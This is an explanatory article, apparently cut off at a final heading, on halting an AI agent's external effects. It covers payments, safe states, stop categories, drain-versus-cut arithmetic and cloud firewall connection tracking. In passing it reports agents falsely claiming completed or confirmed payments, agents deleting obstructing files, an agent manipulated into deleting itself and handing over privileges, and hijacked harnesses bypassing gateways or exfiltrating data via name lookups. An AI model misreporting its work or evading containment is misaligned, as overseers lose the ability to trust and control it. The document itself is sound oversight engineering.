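# Stopping an AI agent's effects on outside systems: cutting the connection and reaching a safe state

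## What it means to stop an agent's effects

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act on outside systems, for example by sending emails, changing database records, booking deliveries or moving money. Each resulting change in an outside system is an effect. Operators sometimes have to stop an agent because of a fault, an attack or a mistake in its instructions. The obvious way is to cut its network connection or shut down its process, but much of what the agent has started runs on other organisations' computers and can continue without it. For example, a bank will still carry out a payment order it has accepted, and a courier will still turn up for a booking.

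"The agent" therefore includes more than the running program. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, lists credentials, triggers for future action and outside commitments among the things that outlast a session. One of its examples is a partially completed purchase.

### One payment, from the model's output to the bank

Suppose a shop's agent has to charge a customer 80 euros. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, the model only emits a structured request, and other code runs the operation and returns the result. This request, known as a tool call, contains the name of an operation, such as "charge card", and its arguments, here an order number and an amount. Until other code runs the operation, the request is only text and nothing outside has changed,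 so stopping at this point leaves nothing to undo.

The program that picks up the request is the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* adds that the harness decides when to stop. In this usage, an agent is the model and the harness together. The harness holds the shop's account key with a payment company, attaches the key to the request and sends it over the internet. When an answer arrives, the harness turns it into text for the model, which then generates the next tool call. The model's only information about outside systems is the text it gets back. If the network fails, that text can be a flagged error message from the application, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes.

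The payment company is the receiving system, which accepts the request and works with the customer's bank to make the effect happen. Stripe, a large payment company, gives each payment a status that changes as the payment advances. Stripe's *How Payment Intents and Setup Intents work* says the shop can cancel before the status reaches "processing" or "succeeded", though Stripe's *Cancel a PaymentIntent* also allows cancellation during "processing" in rare cases. Some payments first put a hold on the customer's money and collect it later, and cancelling in time releases the hold, according to Stripe's *How PaymentIntents work*. Once the status is "succeeded", the money is in the shop's account and the shop can only issue a refund, which is a new payment in the other direction.

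The commit point is the moment along this path after which the sender can no longer withdraw the action by itself. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, counts an effect as executed only once it passes that point, which is the hand-off for delivery for an email and the request that captures the money for a payment. Two parties to one payment can have different commit points. The European Banking Authority (EBA) quotes the rule in the EU's second Payment Services Directive that a payer may not revoke a payment made through the payee after consenting to it. A customer may therefore be unable to withdraw a charge that the shop could still cancel.

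The harness does not observe the commit point. It finds out afterwards, from the reply, if one comes.

### Forty open orders

Later sections return to this invented example. A shop runs an agent that, for each order, reserves stock, charges the customer 80 euros, books a courier and emails the customer, in that order. Someone notices that the agent has been applying wrong prices, and the shop stops it. Forty orders are open at that moment, and the shop must reverse all of them because the prices were wrong. A courier collection is due at 18:00.

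| Orders | Stock | Charge of 80 euros | Courier | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | reserved | – | – | – |
| 10 | reserved | confirmed | – | – |
| 6 | reserved | request sent, no reply | – | – |
| 8 | reserved | confirmed | booked | – |
| 4 | reserved | confirmed | booked | sent |

The shop has certainly taken 22 payments, or 1,760 euros. If all six unanswered requests also went through, it has taken 2,240 euros. Nobody can tell from the agent's records how many of the six did.

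### Three meanings of "stopped"

A message to the shop's manager that the agent has stopped could be making any of these claims:

- The agent no longer communicates.
- No further effect will occur.
- The effects so far are acceptable.

The three differ for the order agent, though people easily confuse them because they nearly coincide for a simple machine. If the shop cuts the connection well before 18:00, the agent can't send anything more. But the courier will still come for the parcels of the 12 orders with a booking, and the payment company may still be processing any of the six unanswered charge requests.

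Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, construct a stricter case, in which the operator appears to have done everything right. An agent has left a message in a durable queue and a reservation with an outside provider. The operator cancels the task and receives a success response, revokes the agent's access token, and confirms that the local process has exited. The effect still happens, because the queue had already accepted the message and a remote worker turns the reservation into a completed action. The operator's observations were all correct, but none of them covered the queue. Zhu and Wang use the term "carrier" for anything, such as this queue, that lets work or authority outlast the process that created it.

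That case is a thought experiment, but Khan observed something close to it in existing software. Using small scripted workflows without a model, Khan tested the pause, cancel and timeout functions of six widely used open-source agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build harnesses. None of the six consistently held effects back as the functions' names imply. In some, a tool's effect occurred after the caller had seen the cancellation or after the framework had reported a timeout. These minimal test programs show that such failures happen, but not how often they happen in everyday use.

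Suppose the shop manages to close every such path: it reaches the courier firm in time, and the payment company confirms that no request is pending. The agent will cause no further effects, but its earlier ones remain: 22 customers have paid a wrong price, four of them have an email confirming it, and stock for 40 orders is still reserved, so nobody can buy it. Zhu and Wang set out a procedure for certifying that an agent's withdrawn authority can produce no new effects, and they state that such a certificate does not establish rollback or business completion.

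Conversely, an agent's effects can end while it is still sending messages, if every receiving system refuses them. Reversing effects to make them acceptable even requires more messages, because each reversal is itself an effect. If each reversal takes one action, the shop needs 78 new actions to release 40 reservations, refund 22 charges, cancel 12 courier bookings and send 4 corrections, before anyone deals with the six unanswered charges. All of these actions need a connection to the outside, though not necessarily the agent's.

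### When the reply never comes

The six unanswered charges are the hardest part of the example, and they would be hard even with good record-keeping. *Challenges with distributed systems*, an engineering article from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, breaks a single request and reply into eight steps, any of which can fail independently of the others. The sender posts the request, the network delivers it, and the receiver validates it and updates its state. The receiver then posts a reply, the network delivers it, and the sender validates it and updates its records.

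In the shop's case, the money moves halfway through the exchange, when the receiver updates its state. The customer has paid nothing if the request is lost on the way out, but has paid 80 euros if the reply is lost on the way back. In both cases, the harness gets no reply before its timeout. AWS tells programmers to treat a timeout as a third result, UNKNOWN, alongside success and failure, and gives the example of a bank withdrawal that may or may not have happened. However, if the network is unavailable from the start or the other machine explicitly refuses the connection, the sender can be certain that the request never arrived.

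More confirmations would not solve this problem. Computer scientists have long illustrated it with two generals who must agree on when to attack, using messengers whom the enemy may capture. Every confirmation needs its own confirmation, so neither general can ever be certain that they agree.

Cutting the network creates this uncertainty because it blocks the replies to any requests under way. Each request becomes an unfinished operation, meaning one whose outcome the shop does not yet know. Killing the harness can have the same effect even on a healthy network, if the process stops after a reply arrives but before recording it.

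Asking the payment company whether it has a charge for the order often works, but Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, shows where it cannot. After a timeout, the request may never have run, it may have run and the reply been lost, or it may still be in flight and run later. A query sent now can show whether the request has already run. If it hasn't, the query cannot show whether it will still run later.

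Li proves this for actions that produce a second effect when repeated, such as a charge with no protection against duplicates. Suppose such a request times out at time *t*₀, and the sender works only from what it can observe. If the sender always gets the job done within some time *T* when the original request never ran, it must in that case send the request again by *t*₀ + *T*. Now suppose the original does run, after a delay *δ*, and queries may not show new effects until after a lag *λ*. If *δ* is longer than *T* + *λ*, everything the sender has observed by the time it repeats the request is the same in both cases. It therefore repeats the request in the second case too, the original runs later, and the customer pays twice. To guarantee that the job gets done without risking a duplicate, the sender needs a known upper limit *Δ* on the delay, so that it can wait until *t*₀ + *Δ* + *λ* and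 then check whether the original ran. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

Reversal has the same problem. The shop might look up the six charges, find none and close the orders. That is correct for any request that never ran, but if a request was still on its way, the customer pays for an order that the shop has already closed.

Li also tested nine recent models on simulated services, injecting the faults and telling the agents to perform every action exactly once. When a request had run and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models caused a duplicate in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked whether the request had run before repeating it. When the request was still in flight, checking found nothing, and the same models caused duplicates in 56% of episodes. Both rates apply only to episodes with the fault, so they don't measure how often such faults occur in real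 services. Waiting helped when delays were short and predictable. When Li drew the delays from a range of 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour before checking still left 16% of episodes without a correct result. The remedy that worked was an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request, which has to be in place before the fault occurs.

Finding out what an agent did requires checking the receiving system, because the agent's own report can be wrong. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, Li's agents reported the task as completed. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a "Pay" button, skipped the step that would have shown it the resulting page, and said it could see a message confirming the payment. The next view of the page still showed the payment form. Anthropic distinguishes an agent's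 transcript from the outcome. A flight-booking agent's transcript may end with a statement that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. The table above is likewise only a transcript for the 40 orders, and the outcomes are in the payment company's and courier firm's records.

### Stopping the messages and stopping the task

There are two broad ways to go about a stop, and they give the operator different knowledge.

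Transport-level disconnection, such as adding a firewall rule or pulling a cable, stops messages between the agent and other systems regardless of what the messages mean. It needs no cooperation from the agent, so it works even if the harness has crashed or is under an attacker's control. The shop's network staff can then establish that nothing has passed the cut since a certain minute, and perhaps which addresses the agent was connected to at the time. If the traffic was encrypted, as it usually is, they cannot tell whether a given message was a charge or a harmless status query. Even if they could read a charge request, they would not learn from it that the charge was the second of four steps, or that the courier comes at 18:00.

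An application-level stop uses knowledge of the task: which steps are done, which the shop may leave as they are, and which it must finish or reverse. The harness, or a supervising program with access to its records, can produce the table of 40 orders. It can hold back the courier booking for the ten orders that have only a reservation and a charge, and it can identify the 12 that need no refund. This depends on the software and its records being reliable, and there is reason to doubt a harness that has been applying wrong prices. For the six unanswered charges, the records show only "request sent", and confirmation has to come from the payment company. This is an example of what network designers call the end-to-end argument, that some guarantees can come only from the programs at the two ends of a connection.

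It matters which of the two the shop uses first. If it cuts the connection first, the agent can't send any more wrong charges, but it also can't cancel the courier, and there may be more orders like the six. If the shop starts with the application, the agent can still cancel the courier, but the shop has to trust a faulty agent for a few minutes longer. Builders of industrial machinery face a similar choice, and their safety standards classify stops by whether the power goes off at once or only after the machine has come to rest.

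## Choosing the state to stop in

Any way of stopping the agent leaves the 40 orders in some condition, and the shop will choose that condition better in advance than in the minutes after someone notices the wrong prices. In engineering, a "safe state" is a predefined condition in which a system can remain without causing further unacceptable harm. For an agent, the definition has to cover both the harness and the outside systems the agent has acted on. The EU's AI Act calls for a halt in a safe state, but the legal scholar Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that such rules rarely specify what counts as one.

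### Going through the actions

The designers first list every action the agent can take on an outside system. For each action, they ask what harm would follow if the agent stopped partway through or just afterwards, and how long the system could be left in that state. They then choose whether to hold, finish or reverse the action, or hand it over to a person. The order agent's list is short, and the time limits in it are the shop's own guesses.

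| The agent stops after | Resulting condition | Can wait | If the order is sound | If the order is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reserving stock | nobody else can buy the goods | a day | hold | reverse |
| a charge with a reply | the customer has paid and nothing is on its way | a few hours | finish | reverse |
| a charge without a reply | nobody knows whether the customer has paid | a few hours | hand over | hand over |
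| booking the courier | a van comes at 18:00 | until 18:00 | finish | reverse |
| emailing the customer | the customer has a written promise | an hour or two | nothing to do | hand over |

The last two columns differ because the right choice depends on why the agent stopped. Finishing the orders is cheapest if the agent's server only needs a restart, but it makes things worse if the prices are wrong. The person who decides to stop the agent may not know the reason yet, so the shop also needs a default. A reasonable default is to hold whatever can wait and reverse only what has a deadline, in this case by cancelling the courier before 18:00. If the orders turn out to be sound, the shop will have to pay for a new courier booking.

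After going through the list, the shop may also decide to change the order of the steps. The agent currently charges the customer before it books the courier. It could instead place a hold on the money, book the courier and then collect the payment. The ten customers with a confirmed charge and no courier would then have only a hold on their cards, which lapses if nobody collects the money, and the shop would have 12 payments to refund instead of 22. Order also matters when an agent moves a record between databases. If it copies the record before deleting the original, an interruption leaves a duplicate instead of possibly losing the record.

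A safe state also has to last without help from whatever has just stopped. Perez describes how, in July 2013, an engineer parked a train loaded with crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The hand brakes were too few to hold it alone, and the air brakes that made up the difference needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town and 47 people died. Similarly, if the harness has to renew each stock reservation every ten minutes, killing the harness releases the stock, and the shop's website may sell the same goods again.

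### Three categories of stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the power. The three definitions in the middle column below come from *Stop Categories*, a page in the robot maker Universal Robots' documentation. The right-hand column gives an equivalent for each in an AI agent.

| Category | Machine | Software agent |
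|---|---|---|
| 0 | power goes off immediately | the operator kills the harness or cuts its connection, and nothing tidies up |
| 1 | the machine comes to rest under control, then power goes off | the harness takes no new orders and brings started ones to a chosen stopping place, then the operator cuts its connection and access |
| 2 | the machine comes to rest under control and power stays on | the harness stops acting but keeps its account keys, memory and connection, ready to resume |

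Universal Robots' *Glossary* says that in a category 0 stop, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, whereas in a category 1 stop it stays on the path. For an agent, leaving the 40 orders in five different conditions is the equivalent of leaving the path.

A category 2 stop resembles pausing an agent while a manager approves a large refund. Universal Robots uses it when someone steps through a light barrier around the robot. The arm halts with its power on, the control system checks that it stays still, and work can resume automatically. A paused agent needs similar monitoring because its keys still work, which also makes category 2 a poor response to a suspected attack. Machine builders do not accept it for emergencies either. ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions*, a page from an industrial robot's manual, requires an emergency stop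 to be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment.

The same manual makes category 1 the default and allows exceptions only for a technical fault in the system. Universal Robots likewise uses category 0 when the robot exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related part of its control system develops a fault, because a controlled stop needs a working controller. For the same reason, an agent's operator has reason to prefer a controlled stop while the harness is reliable, but not when the operator suspects the harness itself. An operator can also combine the two, as when the shop tells the harness to wind down and cuts the connection after 90 seconds regardless of what the harness reports.

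The comparison is limited because a robot's motors are part of the robot, so removing the power stops its motion. The order agent acts through systems that belong to the payment company and the courier firm, so a stop in any of the three categories leaves the van on its way.

### Why an abrupt stop can cause harm

Other stop categories can be safer than category 0. Chemical plants are the standard example. Perez explains that a running plant keeps heat, pressure and reacting material under control, and that cutting the power without regard to them can set off a runaway reaction or cause the toxic gas release that the stop was meant to prevent.

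Operators therefore shut a plant down in an order that engineers work out beforehand. Sensors measure pressures and temperatures, and when a reading crosses a threshold, a safety system moves the shutdown valves and brings the plant to its defined safe state. Plants are commonly built so that losing power or signal has the same result. For example, an electric current holds a valve open against a spring, and the spring closes it when the current fails. A plant built this way can survive an abrupt cut, but only because its engineers built the closing steps into equipment that works without power.

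Legal orders to stop sometimes allow time to reach a safe state too. In the United States, a court that halts operations at a dangerous workplace must let the employer shut down "in a safe and orderly manner". When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, the order took effect immediately, but aircraft already in the air could fly on to their next planned landing.

Software agents can also be responsible for keeping a risk under control. Suppose an agent switches off a fraud check to process a batch of refunds and is meant to switch it back on at the end. Killing the agent partway through leaves the shop without a fraud check, possibly for days, because nobody thinks to look. Perez notes that a clean stop has to close each thing the halted agent left open, one by one.

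### Cut or drain

The order agent has no mechanism that automatically brings its work to a safe state when the connection is cut. The program best placed to carry out the closing steps is the faulty harness, so the shop has to choose between an immediate cut, which leaves those steps undone, and a drain, in which the agent accepts no new work while started work continues to a defined stopping point.

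A rough calculation helps. Suppose the drain takes 90 seconds, during which the agent sends 20 more actions, and each wrong one does 80 euros of harm. An abrupt cut leaves the six unanswered charges, and finding out what happened to each takes 15 euros of staff time. Assume that the drain settles all six. If *p* is the share of further actions that are harmful, the expected costs are:

- drain: 20 × *p* × 80 = 1,600*p* euros
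- cut: 6 × 15 = 90 euros

The two are equal when *p* = 90 / 1,600, or about 5.6%. Above that share, cutting is better.

By this measure, the shop should cut the order agent's connection, since almost every further charge would have the wrong price. The figure is more useful when nobody is sure anything is wrong. Suppose every action is harmful if the alarm is genuine and none is if it is false. The shop should then cut the connection whenever it expects more than about one in 18 such alarms to be genuine. Most alarms worth acting on probably meet that standard.

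The break-even threshold depends considerably on the assumptions. If the drain settles only three of the six charges, it saves 45 euros instead of 90, and the threshold falls to 2.8%. If the shop can shorten the drain to four actions and still settle all six charges, the threshold rises to 28%. Deadlines also raise it. If cutting also meant paying 10 euros for each of the 12 courier visits, the cut would cost 210 euros and the threshold would be about 13%.

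The two options also differ in their worst case, which the averages don't show. Cutting the connection costs about 90 euros, whereas draining may cost nothing or 1,600 euros, because a pricing fault tends to spoil all 20 actions together. A shop that wants to avoid large losses would cut somewhat below the break-even. If an attacker controls the agent, the loss per action could exceed 80 euros.

If the harness can stop sending but keep listening, it avoids part of the conflict. Replies to the six charges might still arrive during the 90 seconds, and the harness would send no further actions in response. This would not cancel the courier, and it works only if the harness carries out the command, but when it does, the approach has almost no downside.

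### A separate program for the closing steps

The shop can also give all the closing steps to a second, much simpler program. The shop cuts off the agent immediately and then starts this program, which has its own account keys and contains no language model. The program can look up a charge, refund it, cancel a courier booking and release a reservation, but it cannot charge anyone. In the calculation above, this approach removes the 20 risky actions and still settles any of the six charges whose outcome the payment company can confirm.

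Built In's *Does Your AI Agent Need a Kill Switch?* describes a related mechanism for agents in normal operation, a gate that checks every proposed action against a fixed list and allows or refuses it without estimating probabilities. *Disconnected but resilient*, by Google Cloud's Meyer and Larmanjat (2026), similarly recommends fixed interlocks between the model and its tools. The interlocks force the agent back to a safe state when it attempts something outside its limits.

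A closing program needs limits on the details of each action as well as a list of permitted actions. If "refund" is on the list without such limits, the program could refund the wrong customer or refund the same one twice. The shop therefore has to restrict refunds to charges that appear in the payment company's own records, once each and never for more than the original amount. The program should also take its list of open orders from storage outside the harness, so that it doesn't repeat any mistakes in the agent's memory. A person still handles cases that need judgement, such as the four customers who were promised a wrong price by email.

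The remedy adds risks of its own. The program holds keys that can move money, and it sits idle most of the time, so a defect or a theft may go unnoticed. Attackers have targeted safety equipment before. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. According to Perez, its makers built it to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

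The command that starts the closing program needs protection too. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. If anyone could trigger the shop's closing program, someone could use it to refund a whole day of sales.

### When contact is lost

In the cases so far, somebody has decided to stop the agent. Connections also fail by themselves, and then each side has to act on the absence of messages. Perez quotes a London railway's 1898 rule book that told drivers how to treat silence. Crews warned following trains by placing small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop, then proceed cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

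Computer systems can apply a similar rule using heartbeats, short messages that one program sends another at fixed intervals to show that it is still there. The shop's control server might send the harness a heartbeat every ten seconds, and the harness would stop acting after 30 seconds without one. At the drain's rate of 20 actions in 90 seconds, the agent could still send six or seven actions before it stopped. A faulty harness might also ignore the rule. An expiring permission avoids that weakness because the receiving system enforces it, accepting the agent's requests only until a set time unless the operator renews the permission. Short permission periods limit the damage after a loss of contact, but a brief failure of the renewal server would then halt every agent the shop runs.

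Some receiving systems go further and reverse some of a disconnected party's actions without needing a message from it. A trader on an exchange usually has open orders, which are offers to buy or sell that nobody has taken up yet. If the trader's connection drops, the offers stand while prices move, and the trader can't withdraw them. Many exchanges therefore offer cancel-on-disconnect, which cancels the trader's open orders when the connection fails. It can't undo completed trades, and the cancellations can do harm. A trader may have bought shares and placed an order to sell something related, so that gains on one would offset losses on the other. Cancelling the sell order leaves the trader exposed to a fall in the share price, which is one reason for exchanges to make the function optional. The shop could ask its courier firm for something similar, such as cancelling any booking that nobody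 has reconfirmed by an hour before collection.

A drone that loses its control link can't just cut its power, because it would fall. The operator therefore loads a lost-link procedure before take-off. The drone typically circles or hovers for a while in case the link returns, then flies back to its starting point or lands. The operator has to choose a procedure that suits the place as well as the aircraft, since a return flight at a preset height of 30 metres is safe over fields but dangerous next to a 50-metre building.

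Meyer and Larmanjat argue that many agents in vehicles and factories should keep working when they lose the network. They recommend switching from the large model in the cloud to a smaller one on the device and carrying over the current context. That makes sense for a vehicle in a tunnel. But the device often can't tell an accidental outage from an operator cutting the connection because the agent is misbehaving, so an agent that keeps working through outages will also keep working when the operator disconnects it. Meyer and Larmanjat also call for a way to halt rogue agents even in disconnected environments. Without one, cutting the network removes the operator's control and leaves the agent running. The order agent does nothing urgent, so it is better for it to stop when it loses contact.

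### Two cases from driverless cars

Robotaxi companies have had to design safe states for vehicles on public streets. In two San Francisco incidents, the choice of state was wrong in opposite ways.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, but hit her and ran over her. It then made a "pullover maneuver" and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres), according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator.

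Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the timing from that report and its technical companion. The car came to rest 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving towards the side of the road, because its software had classified the collision as a side impact and was programmed to respond by pulling over. It reached 7.7 miles per hour. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving again. It stopped after 8.8 seconds because it detected a slipping wheel, not because it recognised that a person was underneath. If it had not detected the slip, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet. California's motor vehicle department later said that the manoeuvre "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury".

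The industry calls the condition the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop, and that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. Leaving the traffic lane is sensible after many collisions, but here it was the worst available option, and the car chose it based on a wrong assessment of what had happened. The first stop was good enough to hold, and the damage came from the move that followed, which corresponds to the order agent's tidying-up. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed an override from remote staff before it moved again.

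The second case began on 20 December 2025, when a power failure darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion.

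Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo withheld the number of stalled cars at a hearing on 9 January, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) disclosed it in a filing to the regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent some time in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most 63 needed someone to fetch the car. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the stops caused by dark signals. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved a car.

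The timeline in the filing is instructive. The first signals failed around noon, and for hours the cars had no notable trouble. Only at about 5 p.m. did requests begin to markedly exceed their usual volume. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back. Queues of this kind build quickly. If remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and twelve arrive, 110 cars are waiting after 55 minutes, and the last of them will wait another 11 minutes. (These rates are invented; Waymo did not publish its own.)

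Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable safe state for one car that gets a quick reply, but not for hundreds of cars that share one pool of staff. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, objects to where the cars waited. He has argued for years that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard, and he doubts that a car should be called highly automated if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. He also noticed that some of the stalled cars were blocking each other.

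Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars there send fewer requests. Operators of software agents could have the same problem. If a payment company has an outage and 500 agents each pause to ask a person what to do, pausing is safe only while there are enough people to answer.

### The kill switch as a last resort

According to the Finnish technology outlet ETN, the security vendor Check Point thinks operators should rarely stop an agent. The company accepts that operators must stop a hijacked agent immediately and automatically, because people can't react fast enough. But it thinks agents much more commonly cause problems by pursuing their task too single-mindedly and, say, deleting files that are in the way. Shutting down such an agent also ends its useful work, perhaps in the middle of a software migration,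 and users who are interrupted too often may start to work around the safeguards. Check Point would rather compare each planned action with the original task, block the dangerous ones and offer the agent a safe alternative.

In Check Point's tests, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as plain blocking did, and the agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did with no protection. ETN notes that these were research experiments, not tests of a commercial product. Check Point also has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it offers agent steering. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch*, a trade-press guide rather than a vendor's, also warns that kill switches can disrupt legitimate work, and it calls the manual button a last resort.

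Straiker, a company that sells a kill switch and so has the opposite interest, replies that blocking one action may not be enough when an agent is compromised, and that security teams need to contain the agent itself. The argument is sound despite that interest. Steering works only if the program that judges each action recognises the harmful ones, and a charge with a wrong price looks much like any other charge. The agent also keeps acting while the shop tries to correct it, so ninety seconds of unsuccessful steering can cost the same 1,600 euros as ninety seconds of unsuccessful draining.

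The two companies agree about hijacked agents but disagree about ordinary faulty ones. How long to try correcting a faulty agent before stopping it depends on how much harm each action does. An agent that drafts reports can safely go through several rounds of correction. For an agent that charges customers, "last resort" is good advice if it means designing the system so that the shop seldom needs the switch, but not if it means trying everything else first once something has gone wrong.

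## Cutting the network connection

The shop can cut off the order agent at any step between the model and the payment company. The harness receives tool calls from the model over the internet and may pass them to a gateway, a server that relays the tool calls of many agents. To reach the payment company, the agent's machine looks up the numerical address for the company's domain name. The request then leaves through the machine's network interface, passes through the cloud provider's firewall and often goes through an outbound proxy, a server that makes connections on behalf of the machines behind it.

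| Cut at | What stops | How soon | What else it interrupts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| access to the model | new tool calls | once the harness has run the calls it already has | every agent on the same model account | the harness keeps running and recording |
| tool-call gateway | calls that go through the gateway | at the next call | other agents, unless the block names one | a log of each call and its arguments |
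| name lookup | connections to names the machine has not recently looked up | minutes to hours | updates, monitoring and most other traffic that uses names | a list of names, with nothing about what the agent sent |
| outbound proxy | new connections, and open ones if the proxy closes them | seconds | everything else that uses the proxy | destinations and times, and full requests if the proxy decrypts them |
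| firewall or security group | new connections, but often not open ones | seconds to a minute | other programs on the machine | memory stays intact, and traffic logs exist outside the machine |
| network interface | all traffic | at once | the operator's own access and the forwarding of logs | memory stays intact but is hard to reach |

### From the model to the network interface

Blocking access to the model preserves the most evidence, because the harness can still receive and record replies to the six unanswered charges. But the harness also still carries out the tool calls it has already received. Its ordinary code may retry a failed charge without calling the model, and some harnesses switch to a second model when the first doesn't respond. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* warns that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it.

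The gateway reads the tool call itself, so the shop can use it to tell a charge from a status query, and to refuse "charge card" while still allowing "cancel courier". Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told IT Brew that he sees benefits in sending tool calls through a proxy or gateway, where staff can look for sudden spikes in call rates, unusually large data pulls or repeated permission denials. However, a hijacked harness could bypass the gateway and use its payment key to contact the payment company directly, unless the firewall forces all traffic through the gateway.

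Blocking name lookups is a poor way to cut a connection urgently, because machines store the addresses they have looked up, open connections need no further lookup, and a program that already has the numerical address never needs one. Conversely, a cloud firewall rule that appears to block everything can leave lookups working. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking*, security groups (the firewall rules attached to a machine) have no effect on lookups through the provider's own resolver, and customers need a separate DNS firewall to filter them. Google Cloud always lets a machine reach its metadata server, which also answers lookups. Microsoft exempts its platform's lookup service by default, though a customer can block it with a rule that names the service. Working lookups hardly matter for an agent with a pricing fault, but a hijacked agent could smuggle out small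 amounts of data inside the names it looks up.

Disabling the network interface is the surest way to stop all traffic, but it also cuts off the operator. TechTarget warns that a network fault can block a kill switch that reaches the agent over the network, and a deliberate cut does the same. The shop should therefore send any stop command to the harness before disabling the interface. Otherwise the harness keeps running and may queue failed requests to retry when the interface comes back.

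The "hard stop" that TechTarget describes also ends the container, the isolated environment in which the agent's software runs. This can destroy the container's memory and temporary files, which may hold the only record of how far each of the six requests got. If the shop has a few seconds, it should first save a list of the machine's open connections and, if possible, a copy of its memory.

Some evidence is kept outside the machine and survives whatever happens to the machine. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud, flow logs record the traffic entering and leaving a network security group (NSG), and Microsoft collects them at one-minute intervals. They contain addresses and ports but no requests. At the rate assumed earlier, 20 actions in 90 seconds, one minute covers about 13 actions, all of which might share a single connection. A shop setting this up today would need virtual network flow logs,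 which replace NSG flow logs. Microsoft has not let customers create new NSG flow logs since June 2025 and will retire them in September 2027, according to its *Create, change, enable, disable, or delete NSG flow logs*.

### Why a new rule can leave old connections open

The firewall is the obvious place to cut an agent's connection, but it is also where an operator can most easily believe the connection is cut when it isn't. Most internet services use TCP, a protocol that sets up a connection between two machines and delivers data in order, resending whatever gets lost. Cloud firewalls usually track these connections. When a rule allows a new connection, the firewall stores the two addresses, the two port numbers and the protocol in a table. It then lets later packets through if they match that entry, without checking them against the current rules, so the operator doesn't have to write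 a second rule for every reply.

A new blocking rule may not affect a connection already in the connection-tracking table. Google Cloud applies such a change only to new connections and lets existing ones persist. Microsoft describes the same behaviour for Azure. AWS keeps allowing packets on a tracked connection until the connection times out.

The timeout is of limited help because it counts only idle time. On AWS, the default is 350 seconds for most of the newest machine types and 432,000 seconds, or five days, for the others. Google Cloud treats an entry as active as long as at least one packet passes every ten minutes. A busy agent never gets near these limits. A quiet agent may not reach them either, since AWS advises customers with long-lived connections to send a keepalive message at least every five minutes so that the entry doesn't expire.

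Programs that call web services commonly keep one connection open and send many requests over it. If the order agent does this, the shop could block the payment company's address and the charges would continue over the open connection, even though the firewall's control panel correctly listed the blocking rule as active. At 20 actions in 90 seconds, the agent would take 800 actions in an hour. If each did 80 euros of harm, the damage would be 64,000 euros.

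If the rules allow all traffic in both directions, AWS doesn't track the connection, and removing one of those rules does cut it immediately. But AWS always tracks connections through a NAT gateway, which machines without a public address commonly use to reach the internet. Removing the same rule can therefore cut off one agent immediately but not another with identical rules.

To end existing connections, the operator needs something that acts on every packet or removes the table entries:

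- AWS recommends a network access control list, which checks each packet without consulting the table. It applies to a whole subnet, so it also cuts off any other machines there.
- Huawei Cloud's *Does a New Security Group Rule or Network ACL Rule Take Effect* describes a system that clears the entries automatically when the rules change, but only for connections that began with inbound traffic. The order agent's charges go outwards, so they would continue.
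- OpenStack, open-source software for running a cloud, once had the same problem. A 2016 fix recorded in OpenStack's *Existing connections are not dropped with ovs-firewall when rule is removed* marks a table entry as invalid when no rule allows the connection any more.
- On a firewall that runs Linux, an administrator can delete the entries by hand.

The shop has to put the blocking rule in force before it breaks the connection, or the harness can open a new one within a fraction of a second. In the Microsoft Learn forum thread *NSG Rule time to be effective*, a Microsoft employee advises allowing about 30 seconds for a change to spread through Azure. The shop should wait that long, end the open connections and then check that traffic has stopped.

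### Dropping and resetting

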